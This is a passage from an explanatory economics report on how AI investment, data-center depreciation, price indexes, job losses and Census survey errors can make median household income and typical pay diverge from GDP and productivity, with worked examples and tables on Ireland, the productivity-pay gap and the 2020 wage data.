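An extra 0.34 points a year would be enough to double the growth that Nolan, Roser and Thewissen found for the US median, although their data cover an earlier period. The Census Bureau now uses the Chained CPI, which accounts for people switching between goods. The choice of price index still affects measured real growth from one year to the next. Median household income was $87,460 in 2025, 4.5 percent higher than in 2024 before adjusting for inflation, according to the bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). If one index put inflation at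 3 percent and another at 2.7 percent, real growth would be 1.4 percent with the first and 1.7 percent with the second.

Households at different incomes also buy different things, so a single price index may not accurately measure inflation for the middle household. BEA (2026) released inflation rates by income group in June 2026. It now calculates real income growth by group using a separate PCE index for each tenth of the income distribution. The indexes use the same product prices but weight them by each group's spending. Food makes up 10.1 percent of spending in the poorest fifth and 6.3 percent in the richest fifth, while financial services and insurance make up 4.5 percent in the poorest and 11.0 percent in the richest.

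Gindelsky and Martin found that inflation differs less between income groups than earlier CPI-based research suggested. Between 2000 and 2012, prices rose about 31 percent for the poorest tenth and 27 percent for the richest tenth. After 2012, prices rose faster for the richest because financial services became more expensive. Over the whole period, inflation averaged 2.28 percent a year for the poorest fifth, 2.18 percent for the middle fifth, and 2.21 percent for the richest fifth, compared with 2.20 percent for everyone.

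For the typical household, the choice between the CPI and the PCE index matters far more than whether the index is specific to its income group. Income-specific indexes may still miss some differences. If poorer households buy cheaper brands and those brands rise in price faster, an index that uses the same prices for every income group won't capture the difference.

### How AI investment could widen the gap

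AI could raise GDP per capita much more than median income even if every household's income grew at the same rate. Suppose a foreign company builds a data center in the five-household economy, where output and income are 500. It imports servers that cost 300 and last three years. The purchase adds 300 to GDP as investment and subtracts 300 as imports, so GDP doesn't change.

The data center then sells computing to customers abroad for 150 a year. Of this, 10 goes to local staff, 100 covers server depreciation and 40 is profit for the foreign owner. Suppose the wages raise every household's income by 2 percent.

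| Measure | Before | With the data center | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per household | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| GNI per household | 100 | 122 | 22% |
| NNI per household | 100 | 102 | 2% |
| Median household income | 60 | 61.2 | 2% |

The Gini stays at 0.48. GNI excludes the owner's profit but still includes the 100 for depreciation, although no resident can spend it and the owner needs it to buy new servers.

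Servers matter so much here because they don't last long. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, based on the profitability of Nvidia's H100 chip, which earned about $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest US cloud companies at $650 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, and estimates that more than half of it replaces obsolete hardware. That share depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts, since annual depreciation would be half as large if servers lasted six years instead of three.

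Half of that spending is about 1 percent of GDP. If depreciation on AI hardware rose from almost nothing to 1 percent of GDP over three years, GDP would outgrow net income by about 0.3 percentage points a year. This would add to a longer rise in depreciation, as investment has shifted from buildings toward equipment and software. The investment firm Marcellus says US depreciation has already risen from 8 percent of GDP to almost 14 percent.

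So far, imports have limited how much AI hardware adds to US GDP. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that US net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent first-quarter growth, and would have contributed more if the parts had not been imported. GDP rises further when companies sell the computing, but part of that increase only covers the cost of the servers.

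AI could also widen the gap through prices. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that quality-adjusted US AI production grew more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that conventional statistics miss most of this growth. Suppose exports of AI services made up 1 percent of GDP and statisticians recorded a one-third drop in their quality-adjusted price. This would lower the GDP deflator by about 0.4 percent and raise real GDP by about as much. Households don't buy their country's exports, so consumer prices and real median income wouldn't change.

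### Ireland's modified national income

Ireland is the clearest real example of output that doesn't reach residents, although most of the distortion there comes from patents, drug makers and aircraft rather than AI. Foreign multinationals produce so much in the country that its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes a separate measure, modified GNI. The figures for 2025, in billions of euros, come from the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*:

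| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Net income owed abroad | −172.4 |
| GNI | 430.0 |
| Depreciation on imported research and intellectual property | −69.4 |
| Income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| Modified GNI | 334.0 |

Ireland's modified GNI is 55 percent of its GDP, so GDP per capita overstates national income per person by about 80 percent. As with the servers in the example, foreign owners bear the cost of depreciation on patents and aircraft, but ordinary GNI counts it as Irish income, so the CSO deducts it. The CSO also removes the income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland, because it ultimately belongs to foreign shareholders.

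Between 2024 and 2025, Irish GDP rose by €40.5 billion and GNI by only €1.6 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Almost all the additional output became income for foreigners. The CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025 (ANA 2025)* (2026) reports that, after inflation, GDP grew 8.0 percent, modified GNI 4.7 percent and consumer spending 2.6 percent. Consumer spending isn't median income, but it is a better guide than GDP to how households were doing. In the first quarter of 2026 the gap reversed, as GDP fell 7.0 percent while consumer spending rose 0.8 percent.

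AI has started to affect the Irish figures too. McNamara's *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance* describes a surge in data center hardware imports and investment. Modified GNI does not adjust for depreciation on foreign-owned servers, so data centers could inflate it much as patents inflate GNI. NNI deducts all depreciation and would avoid this problem. Irish NNI was €303.8 billion in 2025, about half of GDP.

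The United States is in the opposite position because many of the largest AI companies are American, and their profits from data centers abroad add to US GNI. The difference between GNI and GDP slightly narrowed the gap between growth in US GDP per capita and growth in median household income from 1979 to 2013, and AI could narrow it further. But those profits would raise the median only if they reached the middle household.

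## The typical worker's pay and productivity

Median household income is a poor measure of wages, partly because it depends on how many hours people work. A couple who each work 20 hours a week at $25 an hour together earn $52,000 a year. If one of them goes full-time, their income rises to $78,000, though both still earn $25 an hour. Something similar happened in many American families. *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 Years* (Winship, 2024) describes wives working longer hours in better-paid jobs, in an era when the median man's hourly compensation hardly changed for more than 20 years.

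Median household income includes retired households, so it can rise when Social Security benefits increase or fall when the population ages, even if no worker's pay changes. It also counts only money income, so it excludes a raise that an employer gives as better health insurance.

Median hourly pay avoids most of these problems. It is the hourly wage that half of employees earn more than and half earn less than. Median hourly compensation adds benefits, such as the employer's spending on health insurance, pensions and payroll tax. According to *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (Strain, 2019), benefits rose from about 14 percent of total compensation in the 1970s to 19 percent by the late 2010s, so leaving them out understates pay growth. Winship finds that, after inflation, the median hourly wage rose 33 percent between 1973 and 2022 and median hourly compensation rose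 40 percent.

The benefits part of median compensation is an estimate. *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021) explains the usual shortcut, which multiplies the median wage by the economy-wide ratio of compensation to wages. If that ratio is 1.2, a median wage of $20 becomes compensation of $24. If employers give their best-paid staff a larger share of pay as benefits, $24 is too high for the median worker.

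Economists usually compare pay with productivity, meaning output per hour worked, rather than with GDP per capita, which also rises when more of the population has a job. In a competitive market, pay and productivity should be linked. An employer has no reason to pay $20 an hour to someone who brings in $15, and someone who brings in $20 but earns $15 should be able to find a better offer. Under some standard assumptions, average pay then grows at the same rate as average productivity, but median pay need not.

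### The Economic Policy Institute's series

The best-known comparison of pay and productivity is *The widening productivity-pay gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank. It sets both at 100 in early 1948 and follows them by quarter. Pay was 7 percent behind productivity in early 1972, 12 percent behind at the end of 1979 and 40 percent behind in the third quarter of 2026. From the end of 1979 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 96 percent and pay rose 33 percent. In the most recent year, productivity rose 2.0 percent and pay rose 0.4 percent.

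The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* defines pay in these figures as the average hourly compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 percent of private-sector workers. This group excludes executives and most managers, so its average stays close to the median, and the data go back to 1948, further than data on the median. Productivity covers the whole economy, including government and nonprofits, and is net of depreciation.

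The results are sensitive to details. The Economic Policy Institute's earlier analysis, *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*, reported that these workers' compensation rose 14 percent between 1979 and 2019, while the current series shows a rise of about 24 percent. Productivity growth is also higher in the current series, at 69 percent instead of 60, so a large gap remains either way.

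The earlier analysis also follows the actual median worker, and divides the gap into parts. These are the increases between 1979 and 2019:

| Measure, per hour | Growth |
|---|---|
| Net productivity, adjusted with output prices | 72% |
| Net productivity, adjusted with consumer prices | 60% |
| Average compensation, adjusted with consumer prices | 48% |
| Median compensation, adjusted with consumer prices | 16% |

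The first drop in the table reflects the difference between the prices of what workers make and what they buy, the second reflects the fall in the labor share, and the third reflects growing inequality among workers. In annual terms, inequality among workers accounts for 62 percent of the gap, and the other two for 19 percent each. Since 2000, the falling labor share has contributed as much to the gap as inequality among workers. If median compensation had kept up with productivity measured at consumer prices, it would have been $32.71 an hour in 2019 instead of $23.72.

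These four numbers are good evidence of where the income went but much weaker evidence of why. The Institute blames policy, and Mishel and Bivens (2021) make that case at length in *The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States*, citing weaker unions, a lower minimum wage and a tolerance for high unemployment. But new technology that favored highly educated workers could have produced the same numbers.

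### Replies that change the measure

Critics mostly object that the Institute compares unlike things. Strain argues that a test of whether employers pay workers for what they produce should adjust pay for inflation using the prices of what they produce. He also wants to include benefits and use net output, as the Institute does. But he would use the mean wage, which the Institute deliberately avoids, because productivity is itself an average over everyone, including the highly paid.

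Strain borrows a demonstration from the economist Robert Lawrence. Lawrence began with a crude chart of output per hour and hourly wages from 1970 to 2013, and then closed the gap in steps:

- Using net output for the whole economy, per full-time worker, removed 20 percent of the gap.
- Counting benefits removed 8 percent.
- Including managers and professionals, and counting earnings more fully, removed 30 percent.
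- Adjusting pay with output prices removed 35 percent.

Only about 7 percent of the gap was left after the four corrections. The first two are sound, and the Institute already makes them. The other two change the question. Including managers and professionals can't show that the typical worker kept up, because their pay pulled the mean away from the median. Output prices are right for judging whether employers paid workers their share, but consumer prices are needed to judge whether a worker can afford more than her mother could.

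The Heritage Foundation's *Productivity and Compensation* makes similar changes and finds that average compensation rose 77 percent over 40 years, while measured productivity rose 100 percent. It attributes most of the remaining gap to errors in the productivity data. The Institute's reply, *American pay and productivity for typical workers*, fairly traces nearly all of the disagreement to Heritage's use of average pay.

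Winship, of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, did the most careful version of the mean-pay comparison. He looked only at employees in the nonfarm business sector and left out housing, because rent counts as output although almost no labor goes into producing it. By 2022, net productivity was 4.1 times its 1948 level and average hourly compensation was 3.9 times its 1948 level. He also did the calculation for the median worker, and found that productivity rose 111 percent between 1973 and 2022 while median compensation rose 50 percent. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, whose chart Winship had criticized, replied that this conceded the point.

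He was mostly right. Both sides now agree that mean pay roughly followed productivity for most of the period and that median pay did not. They disagree about the cause, for which Winship offers two explanations.

The median worker's own productivity may have grown slowly, in which case median pay may have kept pace with it. Nobody measures individual productivity across the economy, so the evidence is indirect. *Productivity and Wages* (Lazear, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) used education as a stand-in for skill in 40 US industries and found that productivity grew fastest in the industries with the most educated workers. This fits Winship's account but doesn't prove it, because output per worker in an industry also depends on its equipment and its firms' market power. Productivity can therefore diverge between industries without any change in workers' skills.

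The other explanation is that 1973 is a misleading starting point. Winship extends his series back to 1929 and finds that by 1948 the median worker's compensation had grown 38 percent more than productivity, pushed up by New Deal rules, unions and wartime controls. By his measure, it was still 21 percent too high in 1973, so some of the slow growth afterward was a return to normal. Starting from a normal 1973 level, median compensation would have risen 72 percent by 2022 instead of 50 percent, which closes a little over a third of the gap. This adjustment assumes that pay was right in 1929. Someone who thought workers were underpaid then would see the rise by 1948 as a correction and the later fall relative to productivity as a loss of those gains.

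### Does faster productivity growth still raise median pay?

Pay and productivity can diverge even if higher productivity still raises pay. Greenspon and colleagues compare pay to the water in a bucket filled by a hose. If the water level isn't rising, the hose may be leaking, in which case turning up the tap won't help. Or the bucket may have a hole, in which case turning up the tap will help, and the level would have been even lower without the water from the hose.

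The economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tried to tell these apart in a 2017 paper, and the 2021 paper with Greenspon is their update. They estimate an equation of this form:

pay growth = α + β × productivity growth + effect of unemployment

All the terms are three-year moving averages because firms take time to adjust pay. If β is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with an extra point of pay growth, and if β is 0, pay doesn't respond. The constant α captures any steady drag on pay from other causes.

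In the 2017 version of *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?*, each additional percentage point of productivity growth from 1975 to 2015 was associated with 0.73 percentage points more growth in median compensation, close enough to 1 that a one-for-one link couldn't be ruled out. The Economic Policy Institute replied in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* that productivity may well have been pushing pay up, but that pay had stagnated anyway. When it reran the regression for production and nonsupervisory workers, the estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.5 after adding the level of unemployment, and to a statistically insignificant 0.3 after dropping the late 1990s, when productivity and wages both boomed.

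The 2021 update includes the level of unemployment, and its results for recent decades are a good deal weaker. These are the estimates of β when pay is adjusted with the PCE index, with standard errors in brackets:

| Hourly compensation | 1973–2019 | 1997–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, all workers | 0.73 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.17) |
| Production and nonsupervisory workers | 0.49 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.14) |
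| Median | 0.68 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.20) |

Since 1997, plausible values for the link between median pay and productivity range from about zero to above 0.7, which is consistent with either no link or one as strong as in the full period. The estimate is based on 20 overlapping observations. However, tests found a break in the relationship for both measures of typical workers' pay. Greenspon and colleagues suggest that the link may have weakened, or that errors in estimating benefits have grown along with benefits.

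Median pay can stagnate even with a β of 0.68. From 1979 to 2019, net productivity grew 1.36 percent a year and median compensation grew 0.38 percent, according to the Institute's figures. With that β, productivity growth would have added about 0.9 points a year to median pay growth, so other forces must have subtracted about half a point. An extra point of productivity growth would have raised median pay growth to about 1.1 percent a year, or to 0.7 percent with a β of 0.33.

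Comparing Canada with the United States gives some idea of how much those other forces can matter. Between 1976 and 2019, productivity grew 1.0 percent a year in Canada and 1.3 percent in the United States. Measured at output prices, average compensation grew 0.8 percent a year in Canada and 1.2 percent in the United States, but median compensation grew at almost the same rate in both, 0.5 and 0.6 percent. Inequality among workers rose faster in the United States and offset most of its advantage.

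These regressions are of little use for predicting the effects of a technology that raises productivity by replacing workers. They hold unemployment constant, so they leave out job losses, one of the main ways AI could hurt the typical worker. They also average over the different causes of past productivity growth. Greenspon and colleagues note that the cause of faster growth can itself hold down pay, for example when a new technology replaces labor with capital. If AI works like that, β could be well below its historical value. Lazear and colleagues add that a low β could mean either that the median worker's pay responds weakly to her own productivity or that her productivity has grown less than the average.

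### When workers drop out of the median

All the pay measures so far cover only people who have jobs, which matters a great deal if AI eliminates jobs. Suppose five workers earn $10, $15, $20, $30 and $50 an hour, so the median is $20. The table shows how the median changes when some of them are laid off and the others' wages stay the same.

| Who loses their job | Median among the employed | Median with the jobless counted as zero |
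|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 | $20 |
| The two lowest paid | $30 | $20 |
| The three lowest paid | $40 | $0 |
| The two highest paid | $15 | $10 |

When the two lowest-paid workers lose their jobs, the median among the employed rises by half, and with a third layoff it doubles. If the two best-paid workers lose their jobs instead, perhaps because AI can do legal or programming work, the median falls by a quarter. In both cases, the remaining workers' pay is unchanged. The official median could therefore rise or fall as AI spreads, depending on which workers lose their jobs first.

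Counting jobless people as earning zero is better but still flawed. With two of the five workers unemployed, the median is $20, the same as before. Layoffs at the bottom don't change the median until more than half the group is out of work, when it falls to zero. The result also depends on who is counted as jobless. Including everyone without a job would bring in students and pensioners, while including only people looking for work would miss those who had given up.

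### The 2020 wage data

This happened in the official US figures during the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the median weekly earnings of full-time employees every quarter. The table uses its *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers First Quarter 2020* (2020) and its releases for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2020 and the second quarter of 2021.

| Quarter | Median weekly earnings | Full-time employees |
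|---|---|---|
| First, 2020 | $957 | 115.9 million |
| Second, 2020 | $1,002 | 104.5 million |
| Third, 2020 | $994 | 109.7 million |
| Fourth, 2020 | $984 | 111.5 million |
| Second, 2021 | $990 | 113.6 million |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of full-time workers fell by 11.4 million and their median earnings rose 4.7 percent. *The Illusion of Wage Growth*, by San Francisco Fed economists Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), reports that the median was up 10.4 percent from a year earlier and attributes the acceleration almost entirely to job losses among low-wage workers. Wage growth was flat for people who kept their jobs. As employers hired again, the effect reversed, and by the second quarter of 2021 the median was 1.2 percent lower than a year before.

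Job losses in 2020 fell mostly on low-wage workers. Equitable Growth's *The coronavirus recession continues to threaten low-wage U.S. workers* cites an estimate that 16 percent of workers in the bottom fifth of earners were jobless between April and July 2020, compared with less than 4 percent of those in the top fifth. The Labor Tribune's *Wages grew in 2020 because low-wage workers suffered brunt of job losses* reports the Economic Policy Institute's finding that the lowest-paid quarter of workers had held more than 80 percent of the 9.6 million net jobs lost that year.

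It's possible to work out roughly where the median would have been without this effect. Half of the 115.9 million people in the first quarter is about 58 million. Counting down 58 million people from the top of the second quarter's smaller group leads to someone at about the 45th percentile, not the 50th. So if everyone who dropped out had earned less than the median, the comparable figure for the second quarter is the 45th percentile of earnings, which was below the published $1,002. (Some of the 11.4 million had moved to part-time work, so treating them all as jobless goes a little too far.)

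The same job losses affected the productivity–pay series. In the second quarter of 2020, the Economic Policy Institute's pay index jumped 5.3 percent, from 241.0 to 253.7, and productivity rose 3.5 percent. The pay index was 253.8 in the third quarter of 2026, so typical pay shows almost no growth over six years if the comparison starts in the second quarter of 2020, but 5 percent growth if it starts one quarter earlier.

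Changes in who works can also hide raises. Winship finds that median compensation for workers aged 25 to 54 rose 32 percent between 1973 and 2022, but it rose more within each racial and ethnic group, by 38 percent for white workers, 43 percent for Black workers, 36 percent for Hispanic workers and 69 percent for everyone else. The overall median rose less because lower-paid groups became a larger part of the workforce.

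Crust and colleagues removed both distortions by following the same people over time, but their measure covers only those who stayed employed. In the spring of 2020 it was flat, which was accurate for the people it covered, while more than 11 million others had dropped out of full-time work.

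## Errors and gaps in median income statistics

Median household income still counts households whose members have lost their jobs, so layoffs can't raise it the way they raised median earnings in 2020. But it relies on survey interviews, and some people decline them or misreport their income. Some of the resulting errors raise the published median and others lower it. Errors that stay the same size every year have little effect on comparisons over time, so the errors that change matter most for tracking AI's effect on income.

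### How the Census Bureau produces the median

Each year, the Census Bureau adds income questions to the Current Population Survey as the Annual Social and Economic Supplement. According to the supplement's documentation, *Current Population Survey 2025 Annual Social and Economic (ASEC) Supplement*, the sample has about 95,000 addresses. The regular monthly survey supplies 70,000, and the Bureau adds 6,000 to reach more Hispanic households and 19,000 mainly to improve state estimates of children's health coverage. Some addresses are vacant, and the survey excludes people in institutions such as prisons.

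The Bureau gets from interviews to a median in four steps:

1. Interviewers ask the income questions, which cover more than 50 sources, according to the Census Bureau's *CPS ASEC Redesign & Processing Changes*.
2. If someone skips a question, the Bureau fills in an answer taken from a respondent with similar characteristics, such as age and education. Statisticians call this imputation.
3. Each household gets a weight, which is the number of US households it stands for. The Bureau adjusts the weights to make up for households that didn't respond and to match separate estimates of the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin.
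4. The Bureau adds up each household's income, ranks the households and finds the income with half of the total weight on either side.

It then rounds the result to the nearest $10 to protect privacy, which can change the median by $5 at most.

### Households that don't respond

Only 62.0 percent of eligible households responded to the supplement in 2025, compared with 69.0 percent in 2019, according to the Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2025). A lower response rate doesn't bias income estimates if the people who respond are like those who don't. To check whether they are, the Bureau linked the sampled addresses to W-2 forms, the wage reports employers file with the tax authorities. These forms also cover households that refused an interview.

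In every survey from 2020 to 2025, the households that responded had disproportionately high earnings. When the Bureau recalculated the weights using the linked records, it found that published incomes had been about 2 to 3 percent too high since 2020 at almost every level of the distribution. It found no significant bias in the median in the 2017 to 2019 surveys. An error of that size in the 2024 median of $83,730 is about $1,600 to $2,400, which is more than the median's $1,040 rise from 2023 to 2024.

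The supplement asks about the previous year's income, so the bias first affected the figures for 2019. The official median rose 6.8 percent from 2018 to 2019, and removing a bias of 2 to 3 percent would leave a rise of roughly 4 to 5 percent. Comparisons between 2019 and 2024 are safer because the bias was similar in both years.

Nonresponse bias can change from year to year within a group. The published median for Hispanic households rose 5.5 percent between 2023 and 2024. The Census Bureau estimates that nonresponse made the 2024 figure 3.8 percent too high, while the bias in the 2023 figure was not statistically significant. If there was no bias in 2023, the actual increase was about 1.6 percent.

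Lower survey response may have made the median income estimate for 2025 less reliable. The government shutdown that fall stopped the monthly survey's October round, and households seem to have become less willing to respond afterward, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026). Interviewers began asking about 2025 incomes only a few months later.

### Income that people leave out

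People who do respond often forget or omit some of their income. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 income and benefit variables in the supplement with government records covering more than two decades. For nearly half the variables, the survey total was off by more than 40 percent. People who received a payment but didn't report it caused more bias than nonresponse or any other source of error.

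Imputation spreads this error. Suppose 30 percent of retired people have a pension, but a third of those with one don't report it. Only 20 percent of respondents then report a pension. The Bureau fills in missing answers by copying from respondents, so it also assigns pensions to only about 20 percent of the people who skipped the question, when 30 percent should have one.

Underreporting lowers the median, but by less than errors of 40 percent might suggest. A household that has an income of $25,000 and reports $18,000 is below the median either way. Missing income affects the median only if counting it would move a household from below the median to above it. Unreported pensions therefore matter a lot, because many retired households are near the middle once all their income is counted.

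### The linked estimates

The Census Bureau has an experimental project that tries to correct several of these errors together. Bee, Mitchell and colleagues describe the first version, which covers 2018, in *National Experimental Wellbeing Statistics*. They recalculated the weights using linked records, improved the imputation of missing income, and either replaced survey answers with tax and benefit records or combined the two. For earnings, they used both survey answers and tax records, because people misreport their pay to interviewers and tax forms miss cash paid off the books.

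These corrections raised median household income for 2018 by 6.3 percent, or about $4,000. Nearly all of the change came from older people. The median for households headed by someone aged 65 or over rose 27 percent, while the change for younger households was not statistically significant. The official median therefore seems more accurate for working-age households than for retired ones, at least in an ordinary year.

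The error may differ in a bad economic year. The third release of the Census Bureau's *National Experimental Well-Being Statistics (NEWS)* covers 2016 to 2021 and finds that the bias varies by year and by group. For example, the corrected child poverty rate, which accounts for taxes and in-kind benefits, was 1.5 percentage points lower than the survey's in 2018 and 3.8 points lower in 2020. The two rates were not statistically different in 2019 or 2021. The Bureau attributes these shifts to changes in nonresponse and in sources of income, especially the expansion of unemployment insurance during the pandemic.

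The survey could be wrong in a similar way if AI causes large job losses. Suppose a worker loses a $60,000 salary and receives $25,000 in unemployment benefits but doesn't report the benefits. The survey would record a loss of $60,000, although the household lost $35,000. If enough people did this, the official median would fall more than the true median.

The linked estimates can't yet correct for this because they stop in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Citro (2024) considers them a promising way to improve income statistics, along with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's work on dividing national personal income among households.

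### New questions and new weights

Better survey questions can raise reported income even if nobody is better off. In 2014, the Census Bureau redesigned its questions to capture more retirement income and income from assets. It gave the old questions to part of the sample and the new ones to the rest, so its historical tables have two medians for 2013, $51,939 from the old questions and $53,585 from the new ones. The new questions raised the median by 3.2 percent, about as much as two or three years of good growth. A 2019 change in how the Bureau processes answers had a smaller effect, lowering the 2017 median by about 0.4 percent, from $61,372 to $61,136.

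The Census Bureau planned to test online responses to the monthly Current Population Survey in 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN Following Up on the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026). People might report their income differently online than to an interviewer. If the Bureau moved the survey's income supplement online, it would have to run both methods side by side for a year to measure the effect, as it did with the old and new income questions in 2014.

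New population estimates can also change the median. When the Bureau published incomes for 2025, it recalculated the 2024 figures using its latest population estimates, so that both years would have consistent weights. *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls* (2026) describes the differences in the 2024 figures as statistically significant but "substantively minor". Their effect on the median can be worked out from the published figures:

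| Median household income | In 2024 dollars | In 2025 dollars | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2019 | $83,260 | $85,320 | 2.5% |
| For 2024 | $83,730 | $85,210 | 1.8% |

Adjusting for inflation alone would have raised both figures by the same percentage. The 2024 figure rose less, most likely because the new weights lowered it by about 0.7 percent. With the old weights, it would have been about $85,800.

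The change in weights affects measured income growth for 2025. *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026) reports that the median rose 2.6 percent after inflation, to $87,460. If the Bureau had not recalculated the 2024 figure, the rise would have been about 1.9 percent. The Bureau was right to use consistent weights, but anyone who builds a series from the medians in each year's report will unknowingly mix old and new weights.

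### Incomes concealed for privacy

The Bureau also releases anonymized survey records to researchers. Someone with an income of several million dollars might be easy to identify, so for many years the Bureau top-coded the highest incomes, replacing every value above a limit. In the simplest version, the replacement is the limit itself.

Top-coding can completely hide growth at the top. Suppose the limit in the five-household economy is 250. Household E's income of 300 appears as 250, and so does its income of 400 after the economy grows. The mean in the data is 90 both times, although the true mean rises from 100 to 120. The median is 60 in every case. The Bureau later switched to swapping high incomes between similar respondents, which distorts the mean much less.

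Privacy rules can also delay median income figures. A 2026 Commerce Department order stops the Census Bureau from adding more random noise to the data in new official products (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). In August 2026, the Bureau had not set a release date for the 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, its main source of local income data, because it was still working out how to comply (Census Bureau, 2026). It released the national median on September 15 as planned.

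### How large a change the survey can detect

The supplement covers only a sample of households, so a different sample would give a slightly different median. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. The Bureau calls a change statistically significant if it is more than about 1.645 times its standard error. If median income hadn't changed, sampling alone would produce a change that large 10 percent of the time.

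Between 2023 and 2024, the median rose 1.3 percent, from $82,690 to $83,730, but the increase was not statistically significant. The standard error of the change must therefore have been at least 0.76 percentage points. The table shows how often the survey would detect a real increase if the standard error were 0.8 points.

| Real increase in the median | Chance of a statistically significant increase |
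|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% |
| 1.0% | 35% |
| 1.3% | 49% |
| 2.0% | 80% |
| 3.0% | 98% |

If AI raised or lowered the typical household's income by 1 percent in a year, the survey would probably not detect it. A change that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that incomes stayed the same. In 2024 they may well have risen by 1.3 percent or even 2 percent, or not at all.

Changes in median income are harder to detect for smaller groups. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of households, so a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has a standard error about three times that of the full sample. Its median would have to change by about 4 percent in a year for the change to be statistically significant. Changes would be even harder to detect among the households most exposed to AI, such as those of programmers or translators.

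Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. The Census Bureau's program for estimating state and county incomes puts the 2024 median at $81,604, according to *Estimate of Median Household Income for United States*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Before adjusting for inflation, that figure was 5.0 percent higher than in 2023, while the official median rose 3.9 percent. The 1.1-point gap between these growth rates is about as large as the effect AI might plausibly have on the median in a year.

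Small effects become easier to detect over time if they persist, because they accumulate from year to year and sampling error doesn't. Suppose AI reduces growth in the median by half a percentage point every year from 2026. By 2029, the median would be about 2 percent lower than it would have been without AI, enough for an 80 percent chance of detection. The Bureau would publish the 2029 figure in September 2030. The 80 percent chance assumes economists know exactly how the median would have changed without AI, which they won't.

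GDP estimates, by contrast, come out quickly, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis keeps revising them. The bureau builds GDP from many sources instead of one random sample, so there is no single margin of error for how far off the first estimate might be. A revision that added 1 percent to GDP would widen the gap between GDP per capita and median household income without any new information about households.

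### Different households in the middle

Because a different household may be in the middle each year, the change in the median can differ greatly from what happened to a typical household. In this version of the five-household economy, A finishes training and gets a much better job, while B, C and D lose some of their pay:

| Household | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | +250% |
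| B | 40 | 36 | −10% |
| C | 60 | 54 | −10% |
| D | 80 | 60 | −25% |
| E | 300 | 400 | +33% |
| Median income | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The mean rises 24 percent, the median doesn't change, and three of the five households are worse off. The median of the individual changes is −10 percent, which describes the typical household's experience much better than the unchanged median.

Annual income figures hide how much individuals move within the income distribution. In *Income Mobility in the United States* (2009), US Treasury economists Auten and Gee used tax returns to follow the same people over time. Between 1996 and 2005, more than half of taxpayers aged 25 and over moved to a different fifth of the distribution, and about half of those who started in the bottom fifth moved up. Many of the people in the middle fifth in 2005 were therefore not there in 1996. Much of this movement was probably ordinary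 career progress as younger people gained experience, so it doesn't show that new technology is disrupting people's incomes.

The Current Population Survey can follow people for a shorter time. Interviewers contact each address for four consecutive months, then again for the same four months a year later, so researchers can compare many people's incomes in two successive years. But the survey samples addresses, so anyone who moves away drops out of the comparison. That probably includes many people who lost a job and had to move, which would make AI's effects look milder than they are.

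The people who remain also report their pay more accurately. *Earnings Measurement Error, Nonresponse and Administrative Mismatch in the CPS* compared survey answers with Social Security earnings records and found smaller errors among people who answered the earnings questions in both years than among those who answered in only one. These errors still matter more when tracking individuals' pay than when comparing medians. If someone earns $50,000 in both years but reports $45,000 and then $55,000, the data show a 22 percent raise even though their pay didn't change.

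The Atlanta Fed points out that the missing interviews from October 2025 will also leave a gap in year-over-year measures for October 2026, because comparing the same people requires data from both years.

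## Capital income that median figures miss

Even if every household answered the Census Bureau's questions fully and accurately, the official median would leave out much of the income people get from owning things, because money income mainly covers capital income paid regularly in cash. The table follows the definitions in the Census Bureau's *Comparability of CPS Income Data with other Data* and the Social Security Administration's *Income of the Population 55 or Older, 2008*.

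| Form of capital income | In money income? |
|---|---|
| Interest, including interest credited to retirement accounts | Yes |
| Dividends on shares and funds outside retirement accounts | Yes |
| Dividends inside individual retirement accounts | No |
| Rent from tenants, royalties and trust income | Yes, after expenses |
| The rent homeowners save by living in their own homes | No |
| Profits that companies retain | No |
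| Capital gains | No |
| Regular payments from pensions and retirement accounts | Yes |
| Lump-sum withdrawals from pensions and retirement accounts | No |

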